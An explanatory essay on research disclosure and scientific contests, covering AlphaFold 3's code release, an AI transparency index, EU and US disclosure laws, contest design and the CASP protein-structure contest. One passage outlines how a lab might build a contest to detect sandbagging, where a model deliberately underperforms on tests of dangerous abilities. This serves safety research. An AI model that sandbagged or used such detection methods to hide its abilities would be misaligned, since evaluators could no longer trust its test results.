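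Their worry about Google proved reasonable. In May 2024, DeepMind and Isomorphic published AlphaFold 3, which also predicts how proteins bind to DNA and drug-like molecules, in *Nature*. They described the method but left out the code and weights. Scientists could use a free website, but only for non-commercial work, with a daily limit and a fixed list of small molecules. More than a thousand people signed a letter of protest. They pointed out that other researchers could not properly test the claims and that *Nature* normally expects authors to share their code. Pushmeet Kohli, DeepMind's head of AI for science, told *Nature* that the company had to balance access to the model against Isomorphic's commercial drug discovery.

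DeepMind promised the code within six months and released it in November. Scientists can now ask for the weights for certain non-commercial purposes, and DeepMind grants access at its "sole discretion".

By then others had rebuilt much of the system from the paper, without the code. In September, about four months after the paper appeared, the start-up Chai Discovery released Chai-1, which it reported was about as accurate as AlphaFold 3. In November a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology released Boltz-1, with training code and a licence that allows commercial use. The delay probably did most harm to academic biologists who wanted to test their own molecules and couldn't afford to train a model.

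Isomorphic kept much more to itself in 2026. It published a technical report with test results for its drug design engine, including accuracy more than twice that of AlphaFold 3 on one difficult test, but explained little about how the system works. The company uses the engine to develop drugs, alone and with pharmaceutical partners, so it has an obvious reason for secrecy. Competitors now know what accuracy is possible but have to work out how to reach it themselves, and biologists have to take the scores on trust.

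### How researchers measure disclosure

Each of the 100 indicators in the Foundation Model Transparency Index is a yes-or-no question, such as whether the company discloses how much energy it used to train its main model. Wan and colleagues had two people independently answer every question for each of the 13 companies, and they agreed 89.4% of the time. The companies could then correct mistakes or disclose more, which raised the average score by almost 10 points.

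The next table gives the 2025 totals, which Stanford HAI also published in its 2026 AI Index, and two of the subjects behind them.

| Company | Total out of 100 | Computing used in training | Risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | 95 | 100% | 100% |
| Writer | 72 | 100% | 40% |
| AI21 Labs | 66 | 22% | 60% |
| Anthropic | 46 | 0% | 60% |
| Google | 41 | 11% | 20% |
| Amazon | 39 | 11% | 40% |
| OpenAI | 35 | 0% | 60% |
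| DeepSeek | 32 | 44% | 20% |
| Meta | 31 | 22% | 20% |
| Alibaba | 26 | 11% | 0% |
| Mistral | 18 | 0% | 0% |
| Midjourney | 14 | 0% | 0% |
| xAI | 14 | 11% | 0% |

The totals don't show how much companies differ in what they disclose. Anthropic and OpenAI received no points for computing but did better than most on risks, while DeepSeek did the reverse. Twelve of the 13 companies published scores from tests of what their models can do, but only AI21 Labs and IBM released the code and prompts outsiders would need to repeat those tests.

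All the indicators count equally, so a company gets the same credit for publishing its terms of use, which all 13 did, as for revealing the size of its training data, which only five did. A company can also earn a point without giving the information. Wan and colleagues count it as a disclosure if a company says it doesn't know its energy use because its cloud provider holds the figures, and names the provider.

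Fourteen companies submitted reports in 2024 and seven in 2025, so the researchers had to compile the other six 2025 reports themselves, partly with an AI agent that searched for public documents. This drop in cooperation is easier to interpret than the fall in the companies' average score, because only 9 of the 100 indicators stayed the same between the two years.

Ten more companies did not take part. One told the researchers that it wasn't an AI developer, and another that its team was too busy. A third argued that this kind of transparency doesn't suit a company that sells to other businesses. The high scores of IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, which all sell mainly to businesses, make that hard to believe. Business customers may even demand more disclosure, because they take on some of the risk when they build a product on someone else's model.

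Companies have better reasons to withhold information about training. Wan and colleagues think copyright lawsuits discourage companies from describing their data, and that many see their computing power as a competitive advantage. IBM disclosed that its model cost about $10 million to build, including $4 million for processing data. A rival that copied it would save fairly little, so IBM had less to lose by being open. This may help explain why the most capable models often come with the least information, a pattern Lynch (2026) highlights in *Inside the AI Index*.

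The AI Index also includes an Openness Index from the testing company Artificial Analysis, which rates models on how freely people can use them and how much the developer reveals about data and methods. Of the models shown, K2 Think and Olmo 3 32B Think scored highest, with 16 out of a possible 18 points, and Claude 4.5 Haiku scored lowest, with 2. The two leaders are therefore almost fully open, and they were the only models to earn any points for disclosing the data from the first and largest stage of training. Stanford HAI mistakenly describes the points as scores out of 100, which makes even the leaders look secretive.

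### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU to publish a summary of its training data. This is the Act's main publishing requirement, and it took effect in August 2025. The company must name the large public datasets it used and list the top 10% of the web domains it copied from, ranked by the amount of material taken. It can report the total amount of text in broad bands, one of which runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens (words or parts of words). For models already on the market when the requirement took effect, companies have until August 2027 to comply.

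The Act also requires companies to document a model's design, training and computing power. They give this documentation to regulators on request, and some of it to businesses that build on the model, but the public has no right to see it. A voluntary code of practice encourages companies to consider publishing it. By late 2025, seven of the 13 companies in the transparency index had signed the whole code and xAI had signed part of it. These eight scored 11.2 points higher on average than the other five, but Wan and colleagues think the code was too new to have caused the difference. Mistral, the only one of the 13 based in the EU, signed the whole code and scored 18.

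California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, deals mainly with catastrophic risk. It covers developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and places extra duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish a safety framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks and protect unreleased weights from theft. When they release a new model, they must also publish a report on its intended uses, the results of their risk assessments and the role of outside evaluators. Smaller developers covered by the law have to publish only basic facts about the model, such as its languages and restrictions on its use.

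A company can redact trade secrets and security details from these documents, but it has to describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as it can without revealing the secret. This is close to the public log Navaie proposes, except that the company alone decides what to withhold. The company must also keep the unredacted version for five years. The state can fine a company up to $1 million per violation, which is a small sum for a company with $500 million in revenue.

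New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027 and largely follows California's law. Both require large developers to publish a safety framework, but New York gives them 72 hours to report a serious safety incident to the state, while California normally allows 15 days.

None of the three laws requires a company to publish its code, its weights, the size of its model or enough detail to reproduce its benchmark scores. SB 53 doesn't cover training data either, although another California law, AB 2013, requires a general description of it. A company could obey all of these laws and still publish as little about its methods as OpenAI did in the GPT-4 report.

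The timing of these duties also leaves a gap. California requires the report on a model only when the developer makes the model available to someone else. If a large developer uses a model only internally, it sends summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and the public doesn't see them.

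## Posing a problem as a contest or as an open problem

A lab can also publish a problem that it hasn't solved. It can run a contest with a deadline and a scoring rule, or describe the problem and let others work on it as they like. The choice depends mostly on whether people would agree that an answer is right.

### When each form suits

A contest needs a way to score answers with little effort. TopCoder, a company that runs programming contests, scores each entry by running it on hundreds of test cases, so an extra entrant adds almost no work. Human judging takes far more work. First Proof is a 2026 project in which mathematicians test AI systems on questions from their own unpublished research. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) reports that in First Proof's second round, thirty referees read 39 submissions, with two or three referees on each. The organisers would have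 to repeat that effort for every new system.

The test also has to stay hidden, because entrants who can see it will tune their systems to it, sometimes without meaning to. Mathematics is a partial exception. Software for Lean, a programming language for writing proofs, accepts a proof only if every step follows logically, so a contest that uses Lean needs no secret answer key. The solution to some other problems is an object that is hard to find but easy to check, such as a graph with certain properties. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, built a set of 50 unsolved problems of this kind, called FrontierMath: Open Problems. But most research mathematics requires a general proof and produces no such object. The checks can also fail. Adamczewski and Bloom note that Epoch removed two problems in July 2026 because its software wouldn't reliably recognise a correct solution,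 and that Epoch thinks 10–40% of the set may be unsolvable.

Finally, the goal must not change. People will spend weeks on a contest only if they trust the organisers to keep to the scoring rule. If the organisers discover halfway through that the rule rewards the wrong thing, they have to either pay for work they don't want or cheat the entrants who followed the rule.

An open problem is better than a contest when people disagree about what counts as success. Suppose a lab asks how to make a language model honest. One researcher may want the model to stop stating falsehoods, while another wants it to give its real reasons for an answer. To run a contest, the lab would have to pick one of these goals, and entrants would work only on that one. If the lab publishes an open problem, someone can reply with a better definition of honesty or show that the lab has asked the wrong question.

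### What a lab risks by asking

A lab that poses a problem as a contest can lose it in public. If a rival wins, journalists will report that the rival is ahead on a problem the lab itself called important. If the lab doesn't enter, people may wonder why. Posing an open problem is safer because the lab only admits that it has no solution and asks for help, without making a claim to be ahead that others could disprove.

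Contests and open problems both show competitors what a lab is working on, so a lab is unlikely to publish a problem whose solution it hopes to sell. Open problems are also easy to ignore, whereas a contest's prize and deadline give people a reason to start soon, and its ranking gives unknown researchers something to show an employer. *Incentives and Problem Uncertainty in Innovation Contests* (Boudreau, Lacetera and Lakhani, 2011) reports that, according to TopCoder's executives, programmers performed about equally well with or without a cash prize.

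### How many rivals to admit

More entrants give the organiser more chances of a good answer. If each of n entrants independently has a chance p of solving the problem, the chance that at least one succeeds is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If 20 entrants each have an independent 5% chance of solving a problem, the chance that at least one of them solves it is 64%. Adding rivals makes each entrant less likely to win, so each may not try as hard. If the organiser admits 40 people and each one's chance of solving the problem falls to 4%, the overall chance still rises to 80%. The extra people stop helping once individual chances fall to about 2.5%. They also add little if everyone tries the same method, because they tend to succeed or fail together.

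In some economic models, extra competitors reduce effort so much that a contest should admit only two. Boudreau and colleagues tested this with TopCoder's records from 2001 to 2007. In each contest, programmers had 75 minutes to solve three problems. TopCoder divided them into "rooms" of up to 20 people, who competed mainly with others in the same room. Every room in a division had the same problems, but some had fewer people, partly because not everyone who registered turned up. Boudreau and colleagues could therefore compare results on the same problem in rooms with, say, 15 and 20 competitors. They had 9,661 such results from 645 problems and adjusted for the programmers' past ratings.

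They also separated problems that belonged to one field, such as geometry, from problems that combined several. Single-field problems usually have a standard method, but it is less clear how to begin one that combines fields.

| Type of problem | Change in average score per extra competitor | Change in best score per extra competitor |
|---|---|---|
| All | −4.6 points | −0.9 points |
| One field | −8.1 points | −5.5 points |
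| Several fields | −2.3 points | +2.2 points |

These effects are small compared with the average room score of 283, but they add up as more competitors join. Five more competitors would lower the best score on a one-field problem by about 27 points and raise it by about 11 on a problem that combined fields. Boudreau and colleagues conclude that organisers should open a contest to everyone only when the problem is highly uncertain.

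The evidence for limiting the number of entrants in routine contests is stronger than the evidence for admitting more entrants to contests on uncertain problems. Boudreau and colleagues give no margin of error for the gain of 2.2 points. A rough calculation from the errors they do report puts its standard error at about 1.9, so the true effect could be zero. They have better evidence that extra rivals do less harm on uncertain problems than on routine ones.

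*Incentives in Contests with Heterogeneous Solvers* corrects an earlier model and shows that some highly expert entrants may try harder, rather than slacken, when more rivals enter, because they expect to need a better answer to win. The TopCoder data don't show this. As rooms grew, the highest scores within a room fell more than the middling ones, although Boudreau and colleagues warn that this may be because nobody can score below zero.

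The results from TopCoder's contests may not carry over well to AI labs. Nearly all the contest rooms had 15 to 20 people, and the problems were short puzzles that TopCoder's staff designed. A programmer in a 75-minute contest can only decide how hard to concentrate, while a lab decides how many researchers and how much computing power to commit, and could respond to more rivals by not entering at all.

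### When entrants should see each other's work

An organiser can also let entrants copy from one another during the contest. Boudreau and Lakhani (2015) tested this in *"Open" disclosure of innovations, incentives and follow-on reuse* by randomly dividing 733 TopCoder members into three groups of similar skill. The members had two weeks to write a program that labelled genetic sequences quickly and accurately, a task that came from Harvard Medical School. One group could read every submission as soon as someone made it. The second saw only scores and rankings until the end, and the third began sharing in the second week.

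| | Shared at the end | Shared from the second week | Shared throughout |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who submitted | 46 | 43 | 33 |
| Submissions | 319 | 236 | 99 |
| Different approaches | 27 | 25 | 19 |
| Best score out of 100 | 71 | 83 | 100 |

Sharing code throughout the contest discouraged people from taking part, and those who did reported working about 10 hours instead of 14. Yet the group that shared produced the best program. Of its 33 submitters, 30 read other people's code, and most of them improved on the same few promising approaches. The group that worked in secret tried more ideas but wasted more time on poor ones.

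Boudreau and Lakhani warn against concluding that sharing always gives better answers. The popular approach happened to be a good one for this problem, but on another problem an early success could lead everyone to a dead end. They also ran each arrangement only once, so a single gifted programmer could have raised the best score in the sharing group, especially since everyone else could copy that person's code.

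The groups also differed in how prizes were split. Each group had $1,000 a week in prizes, but in the group that shared throughout, half went to people whose earlier code the winners had used. Smaller prizes for the winners may therefore explain some of the drop in effort. Even so, the group that began sharing in the second week fell between the other two on every measure in the table, which is some evidence that a contest can collect independent ideas first and combine them later.

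ARC Prize, a contest built on visual puzzles that are easy for people and hard for machines, pays winners only if they publish their code. In 2024 the highest-scoring team, MindsAI, declined to publish and gave up its claim to a prize, so the prizes went to teams with lower scores. The rule gives later entrants code to build on, but a company whose method is worth more than the prize has little reason to accept it, so the public may never see the best method.

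### Seven cases compared

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) is probably the best-known list of open problems in the field. Its authors worked at Google, OpenAI and two universities. OpenAI also published its own lists, called Requests for Research, and said working on them was a good way to get a job there. The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit unrelated to ARC Prize, offered money for ideas about "eliciting latent knowledge", which means getting a model to report what it knows even when people can't check. The Inverse Scaling Prize was a contest to find tasks on which larger language models do worse than smaller ones.

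| Case | What the organisers asked for | How they judged answers | What came back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concrete Problems, 2016 | Work on five problems, such as stopping a robot from causing damage as a side effect | They didn't | Many papers, and later some scored tests |
| Requests for Research, 2018 list | Solutions to seven problems from OpenAI's own work | No ranking or prize | Papers on some of the topics, though it is hard to say which ones the list prompted |
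| Latent knowledge prize, 2022 | A training method that would make a model report what it knows | Staff looked for a case in which each proposal would fail | 197 proposals and 32 prizes, but no solution |
| Inverse Scaling Prize, 2022–23 | Tasks that get harder for models as the models grow | Tests on models of many sizes, then reviewers | 11 third prizes; no first or second prizes |
| ARC Prize, 2024 | A program that solves hidden puzzles | Automatic scoring | Published code from the winners, but not from the top scorer |
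| First Proof, second round, 2026 | Proofs of ten results that the contributors had already proved | Expert referees who didn't know whose work they were reading | At least one passing answer to 7 of the 10 |
| FrontierMath Erdős, 2026 | Proofs or disproofs of 68 unsolved conjectures | Lean software, with a fixed budget | 2 solved by one of the first five models |

First Proof is closer to an exam than to a set of open problems. In the first round, the mathematicians who ran it posted ten questions, kept their own proofs encrypted for a short time, and described the exercise as a way to assess current AI systems. They knew that every question had an answer and roughly how hard each one was. An organiser who uses unsolved problems knows neither, so if every system fails, the organiser can't tell whether the systems are weak or the problems are impossible.

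The latent knowledge prize shows that an organiser can pay for answers to a question with no agreed measure of success. The Alignment Research Center offered up to $50,000 for a proposal, but its largest awards were $20,000. It gave $274,000 in total, including small sums for honourable mentions, and paid for useful partial ideas instead of waiting for a solution. Entrants had to trust the staff's judgment, and assessing the proposals took a lot of skilled reading, which would have been much harder with 10,000 of them.

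The Inverse Scaling Prize had a clear measure, but many of its results didn't hold for larger models. Google researchers soon tested the 11 winning tasks on a larger model. Performance still fell steadily with model size on only four of them. On six others, it fell and then recovered in the largest model. The organisers had found real failures in the models of the time, but many of these were less useful for predicting how future models would behave than the organisers had hoped.

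### How keeping count turns an open problem into a contest

The mathematician Paul Erdős, who died in 1996, posed many hundreds of problems and offered cash for some of them, but nobody ranked the people who tried to solve them. In 2023 Thomas Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester, began collecting the problems on a website that marks which remain unsolved. The website made solutions easy to count, and by the end of 2025 many people were using AI to add to the total. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) calls the problems "something of a central benchmark" for AI in mathematics, though an informal one.

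The count was a poor measure of ability. Bloom had objected to using his site this way because the problems differ so much in importance and difficulty. A forgotten problem that an AI system solved with a small change to a familiar technique would count as much as the unit distance conjecture, a famous problem that an OpenAI model resolved in May 2026. Solved problems can also be hard to count. An earlier team ran an AI system on 353 formal statements of Erdős problems and resolved nine, but Adamczewski and Bloom point out that the nine came from only seven problems, of which four were unambiguously resolved.

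People who announce solutions also rarely say how many problems they failed to solve. Adamczewski and Bloom quote the mathematician Terence Tao: "Successes are announced and failures are not." A lab that solves five of the ten problems it tries has the same public count as a lab that solves five of 500.

FrontierMath Erdős replaced the informal count with a test that has fixed rules. Bloom chose 68 conjectures that he considered important and difficult, all unsolved in August 2026. Each AI system gets one attempt at each conjecture, with a limit of 72 hours and $300 of computing. In the first results, GPT-6 Astra solved two and the other four models solved none. The test has no deadline or prize, but it lets readers compare systems on equal terms, and a lab can do badly on it in public.

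The budget affected the score. Epoch made further attempts with GPT-6 Astra, spending more than $220,000 in all, and the model solved five problems at least once. It had solved the original two every time Epoch tried them, so those successes were probably not luck. Its solutions to the other three cost between $363 and $1,384 each, above the official limit of $300. Epoch rightly excludes these three from the score, but someone who reads only "3%" could underestimate what the model can do with a larger budget.

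Requiring Lean also changes what the test measures, because a model could find an excellent argument and run out of money while translating it. The OpenAI model's proof about unit distances took 18 pages in ordinary mathematical language, but the Lean version took 1.2 million lines, mainly because the proof relied on an advanced result that nobody had yet written in Lean.

By 29 October, people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems, according to Epoch AI's results page, *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Many of the solutions came from OpenAI's release of more than 700 proofs that month. The 17 include solutions by anyone, with any budget and any amount of human help, so they can't be compared with the 2 from the first official run, and Epoch lists them separately. The published proofs also make the test less useful for future models, which may be trained on them.

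Epoch tries not to treat all solutions as equal in its other set, FrontierMath: Open Problems. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026) explains that mathematicians helped sort the problems by significance. Epoch adds a solution to its main chart only after a mathematician has confirmed it.

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* posed open problems, including how a system could explore its surroundings without doing anything disastrous. That problem also became a benchmark, though more slowly. In 2019 OpenAI released Safety Gym, a set of simulated robot tasks that counts how often a robot breaks a safety rule while it learns. Researchers could then compare methods by score, but a method that does well there may still be unsafe in a hospital.

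### Choosing a form for one safety question

Suppose a lab wants to learn how to detect sandbagging, which is when a model deliberately does badly on tests of dangerous abilities. The lab could decide what to publish by working through six questions.

1. Would experts agree on whether an answer is right? If a model began sandbagging on its own, they might not, because nobody would know for certain what it could really do. But the lab can train some models to hide an ability, and it will know which ones they are. It should treat these as two separate problems.

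2. Can the lab score answers cheaply? It can for the models it trained. It could prepare 100 models, half of which hide an ability, and count how many each entrant's detector labels correctly.

3. Can it keep the test hidden? Entrants could send in their detectors, and the lab could run them on models that no outsider has seen. It should also keep a second set for checking the winner. Someone who guesses at random will get about 50 right, but the best of 200 random guessers will probably get about 64.

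4. Would a high score answer the original question? Only in part. A detector might recognise traces of the lab's special training, and those would be missing from a model that had learned to sandbag by itself.

5. Would the lab still hold the contest if a rival might win? If not, it should give the models and the prize money to an independent organiser.

6. Could the answers help someone to hide a model's abilities? If so, the lab should apply the same tests as for any dangerous result before it asks people to publish their methods.

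If the last two answers raise no obstacle, the lab should publish the general question as an open problem and limit the contest to the models it trained. It should say in the rules that winning doesn't prove a detector works on other models. Nobody has a standard method yet, so it makes sense to let everyone enter. The lab could keep entries private for the first half of the contest, then share them in the second half and pay people whose early ideas the winners use.

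## How the CASP contest is run and how it steered protein research

CASP, short for Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction, is a blind test of how well computers can predict the shapes of molecules. The computational biologists John Moult and Krzysztof Fidelis founded it in 1994, and it has taken place every two years since. Most rounds have dealt mainly with proteins. A protein is a chain of small molecules called amino acids, which folds into a three-dimensional shape that largely determines what the protein does. Finding that shape in a laboratory can take months or years. Entrants in CASP receive the order of a protein's amino acids and predict its shape.

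### One round from start to finish

The organisers first need structures that biologists have solved, or soon will, but haven't published. For the 2026 round, CASP accepted offers of these structures, which it calls targets, until 10 July. The biologists had to keep their results out of papers, preprints, conference material and public archives until the entrants had finished. In return, they could co-author papers in a special journal issue. The predictions sometimes help the biologists too. In 2024 an assessor used predictions to suggest improvements to three of the experimental structures, according to *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology* (Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues, 2026), the organisers' overview of that round.

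In 2026, CASP started releasing the amino acid sequences at the end of April and planned to release the last by 31 July, a month before the season closed. It counted 269 registered groups, including 74 servers, which are programs that make predictions without human help. The rest were expert groups, who can also use their own judgment.

Many proteins work as complexes, in which several chains fit together. CASP had entrants predict these in two stages. Entrants first had to predict a complex without knowing how many copies of each chain it contained, which researchers often don't know either. CASP then told them the numbers and let them try again, this time with access to ready-made predictions from a group called MassiveFold. In 2024 MassiveFold supplied about 8,000 predictions for each of many targets, which helped some weaker groups catch up but generally didn't improve the best results.

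A separate team of assessors judges each category by comparing the predictions with the experimental structures. Assessors can't compete in the part of the contest they judge, and entrants can't contact them directly. The assessors can add new measures of accuracy, but where possible they also use the previous round's measures so that people can compare the two rounds. Letting assessors add measures makes it harder for entrants to tune their methods to one known score, but it gives the assessors a good deal of discretion. In 2024 CASP had two teams judge the RNA predictions separately.

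Every entrant must also submit an abstract describing their method. Entrants without one receive "no recognition by the assessors and no talk at the conference". An abstract reveals much less than the code that ARC Prize winners must publish, and few people could rebuild a system from one. But the rule prevents a company from taking credit for a win while saying nothing about how it won.

The test is blind, so entrants can't look up the answer, but they can often find the structure of a related protein in the Protein Data Bank, the public archive, and use it as a template. CASP has therefore traditionally judged proteins with no useful template in a separate category, called free modelling. These targets best test whether a method can predict a shape that nobody has seen.

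### How CASP scores a prediction

CASP's best-known score is GDT_TS, which runs from 0 to 100. The scoring software lays the predicted chain over the experimental one and measures how far each residue (amino acid) is from its true position. It then counts how many residues fall within each of four distances, measured in ångströms (ten-billionths of a metre).

GDT_TS = (P₁ + P₂ + P₄ + P₈) / 4

P₁, P₂, P₄ and P₈ are the percentages of residues within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms of their true positions. If a prediction places 60% of residues within 1 ångström, 80% within 2, 90% within 4 and 95% within 8, its score is (60 + 80 + 90 + 95) / 4 = 81.25.

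The wide distances give credit for getting the general shape right, which was useful when most predictions were poor. A stricter version, GDT_HA, uses distances of 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 ångströms. If 35% of the residues in the same prediction were within 0.5 ångströms, its GDT_HA would be only 66.25.

Both scores average over the whole protein, so they can hide a serious mistake in one place. Suppose 12 of a protein's 300 residues form the pocket where a drug would attach. A prediction that gets those 12 badly wrong and the rest exactly right scores 96, but a drug designer would find it useless. AlQuraishi (2018) made this objection to both scores in *AlphaFold @ CASP13*, and added that biologists often care most about a small part of a protein.

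Assessors usually rank the groups by converting each result into a z-score, the number of standard deviations it is above the average entry for that target, and adding up each group's z-scores. If the average is 50 and the standard deviation is 10, a prediction that scores 75 has a z-score of 2.5.

The winner can depend on which predictions the assessors count. Entrants can submit up to five for each target and say which one they trust most. *Assessment of Protein Complex Predictions in CASP16* reports that the groups MULTICOM and Kiharalab did best in 2024 when the assessors took each group's most accurate prediction, but their lead was smaller when the assessors took the one each group had put first. Kryshtafovych and colleagues measured how well the surfaces between chains matched and put a different group ahead. The prediction a group puts first is the better guide for a biologist, who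 doesn't know the right answer and so can't pick the best of five.

### AlphaFold's results in 2018 and 2020

DeepMind first entered CASP in 2018, under the group name A7D. *Protein structure prediction using multiple deep neural networks*, by Senior, Evans and colleagues, describes its three systems, which all used a neural network to predict the distances between pairs of residues. DeepMind's AlphaFold came first in free modelling, ahead of a group led by Yang Zhang, then at the University of Michigan. It won again in 2020 by a much larger margin.

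| | 2018, free modelling | 2020, all protein targets |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold's total z-score | 68.3 | 244.0 |
| Next group's total z-score | 48.2 | 90.8 |
| AlphaFold's GDT_TS | 61.4 (average) | 92.4 (median) |

The table can't show exactly how much AlphaFold improved, because the two columns cover different targets and z-scores depend on how well everyone else did. But the 2020 system was clearly much better. The Decoder's *CASP15* reports that the system matched the accuracy of experiments on 70 of nearly 100 sequences.

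To judge how unusual the 2018 result was, AlQuraishi compared it with the average gain per round between 2012 and 2016. The second-placed group had improved by about as much as he would have expected, and AlphaFold by nearly twice as much. He warned readers not to rely too heavily on this comparison, because it used only a few rounds and the difficulty of the targets varies. He also thought that predicting the general shape of proteins might be a solved problem in four years if the new trend continued, but DeepMind reached that point in two.

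### How academics took the first defeat

Mohammed AlQuraishi, then a research fellow at Harvard, had entered CASP himself and wrote about DeepMind's 2018 win as one of the losers. He described "existential angst" among the academics at the conference. Many first feared that DeepMind had found a brilliant idea they had all missed. They were relieved to learn that its ideas were close to their own, and then began attributing its success to Google's money. Younger researchers wondered whether to leave the field, since the best work might now happen inside companies.

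AlQuraishi thought money was only part of the explanation. He guessed that half of AlphaFold's advantage came from simple, good ideas and half from sophisticated engineering. About ten people at DeepMind had beaten dozens of academic groups with decades of experience, which he called a serious indictment of academic science. University labs rarely employed well-paid software engineers, and they guarded their discoveries from one another.

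AlQuraishi blamed CASP for some of that secrecy. Research groups kept their best ideas to themselves until the results came out, so they shared them only once every two years. Jinbo Xu's group had worked out how to predict distances between residues, while Zhang's group had a better program for turning predictions into a folded shape. AlQuraishi thought the two combined might have rivalled AlphaFold, but Xu posted his paper only a few weeks before the results, too late for anyone to use it in that round.

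CASP also made things harder for unusual methods. AlQuraishi's own program produced chains with physically impossible angles, and CASP's software rejected every prediction. He had to correct the angles with another program, which changed the predictions' accuracy and partly defeated the purpose of his method. The check was reasonable, since a biologist can't use an impossible structure. But a new approach may be good at one part of a problem long before it is good at all of it, and a contest that scores only finished structures doesn't measure that early progress.

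AlQuraishi was even harsher about drug companies, which had let an outsider beat them on a problem that mattered far more to their business than to Google's. He also pointed out that academics had made an equally large advance between 2014 and 2016, which got few if any headlines. So some of the attention AlphaFold got in 2018 was due to DeepMind's publicity department.

His account was widely read, but it was one person's view, written just after the conference. In *AlphaFold2 @ CASP14* (2020), he complained that he had become the spokesman for a field "far too big and diverse" for him to represent. The gloomiest prediction in his first post, that academics would get only the crumbs, has not come true. Academic groups still enter CASP and often do slightly better than AlphaFold alone, though most now build on DeepMind's software. By 2022, Zhang told Nature in *After AlphaFold* that "Everyone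 is using AlphaFold."

### What CASP caused and what it didn't

Moult thinks DeepMind chose protein structure because the company could find out "in a clean way" whether it had succeeded. Randolph (2026), in *Why Google DeepMind broke up the AlphaFold team*, quotes him as saying that the company wanted to convince itself as well as the world. Protein structure also had obvious uses in medicine, and anyone could download the training data. An AI company with almost no record in biology particularly needed an outside assessment of its results. AlQuraishi thought the 2018 result would have been much less convincing if DeepMind had announced it without CASP.

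CASP's scoring also influenced the design of AlphaFold. DeepMind entered three systems in 2018, and for one of them it trained a neural network to estimate the GDT_TS that a candidate shape would receive. It used these estimates to choose between candidates.

But CASP can't explain the timing of the breakthrough, since the contest was already 24 years old when AlphaFold first entered. According to AlQuraishi, accuracy in free modelling had hardly changed for about ten years before 2012. The contest and the prestige of winning it were the same throughout, so they weren't enough to produce the breakthrough.

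Progress resumed when researchers learned to use evolutionary data to predict structure. If two residues touch, a mutation in one often leads to a mutation in the other, so a program can infer which parts of a protein lie close together by comparing its sequence across many species. This works only if biologists have published enough sequences. AlQuraishi noticed that some programs using this method did better in 2018 than in 2016 even though nobody had changed them, apparently because more sequences had become public. Deep learning then made much better use of the same information.

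In 2022, CASP added a category for RNA, a chemical relative of DNA that also folds into complicated shapes. Deep learning had already succeeded at predicting protein structures, but in 2024 the best deep learning methods for RNA were still no better than traditional ones, and nearly all predictions were poor unless a related structure was already public. Kryshtafovych and colleagues think the main reason is probably a shortage of data, as the Protein Data Bank contains far fewer RNA structures than protein structures. It released only 116 structures made up of RNA alone in 2024. RNA structures may also be inherently harder to predict.

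| | Contest | Plentiful public data | Deep learning | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proteins, about 2002–2012 | Yes | Partly | No | Almost none in free modelling |
| Proteins, 2016–2020 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Very fast |
| RNA, 2022–2024 | Yes | No | Yes | Little |

The table suggests that a contest achieves little without data and a method that can use them. It can't show how much a contest adds when both are available, because that would require comparison with a similar field that had plenty of data and deep learning but no contest. CASP probably brought DeepMind to the problem sooner and made people believe the result. Most of the accuracy came from the thousands of biologists who put their structures and sequences in public archives, and from the researchers who learned to use this data.

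DeepMind's software also had a large effect on rounds the company didn't enter. Predictions of protein complexes became far more accurate in 2022, which Kryshtafovych and colleagues attribute directly to AlphaFold's methods. In 2024 they ran AlphaFold 3 as a comparison in the category for drug-like molecules, and it comfortably beat every group that entered. CASP measured these advances, but DeepMind had its own reasons for making them.

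### Steering effort by changing the categories

After 2020, CASP had little progress left to measure on single proteins. The median GDT_TS of the best predictions for each target was above 90 in 2020, rose slightly in 2022 and hardly changed in 2024. Kryshtafovych and colleagues think these scores have reached a ceiling, because the experimental structures also contain small errors and no prediction can match them perfectly. Predictions of protein complexes also improved little in 2024, but the organisers still see room for improvement there.

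CASP responded by moving to problems that deep learning hadn't solved. For 2026, the organisers gave biologists the rule of thumb that a structure probably isn't hard enough for CASP if AlphaFold 3 can model it well. The next table lists the main categories and how entrants did on similar problems in 2024.

| Focus in 2026 | Results in 2024 |
|---|---|
| Immune complexes, such as an antibody attached to its target | Poor scores on 3 of 8 targets, even from the most successful group |
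| Ligands, here meaning drug-like molecules attached to a protein | AlphaFold 3 placed about half of them accurately enough for a chemist |
| RNA, DNA and their complexes | Very poor without a related structure to copy |
| Ensembles, the different shapes that one molecule can take | Accurate new shapes for 1 of 10 targets |
| Difficult proteins, including very large ones | Large targets accounted for 18 of the 21 weakest results |

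How good the ligand results look depends on the threshold. Specialists usually count a prediction as a success if it is within 2.5 ångströms of the true position, but Kryshtafovych and colleagues think a chemist deciding which compound to make next would want something closer to 1 ångström. AlphaFold 3's median error was just over 1 ångström, so it meets the first threshold easily and the second only about half the time. The targets were also fairly easy, because the Protein Data Bank already held similar structures for many of them.

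Drug designers also need to know how tightly a molecule binds. Entrants had to rank compounds by binding strength, and the best rank correlation was 0.42, where 1 is a perfect order and 0 is no better than chance. If there were no ties, that means ordering about 71% of pairs correctly, compared with 50% by guessing. CASP then gave entrants the true structures and asked them to try again, but their rankings did not improve. More accurate structures alone may therefore not be enough to predict binding strength well.

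The new categories seem to attract researchers. About 25 research groups entered the RNA category in 2022. Partway through the 2026 season, CASP had received RNA predictions from 103 groups, slightly more than the 99 that had submitted shapes for single proteins. The two RNA figures may not count groups in the same way, since one laboratory can register several, but interest has clearly grown. However, the best RNA predictions in 2024 were no more accurate than those in 2022.

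The organisers' choice of difficult proteins is harder to understand. They list membrane proteins, which sit in the outer layer of a cell, among the "critical weaknesses" of current methods. But in the organisers' overview of 2024, Kryshtafovych and colleagues found no difference in accuracy between membrane proteins and others over three rounds. That comparison included only 15 membrane proteins, so the organisers may have been right to collect more. If predictions are just as accurate for the new ones, the organisers will have directed entrants to a problem that doesn't exist.

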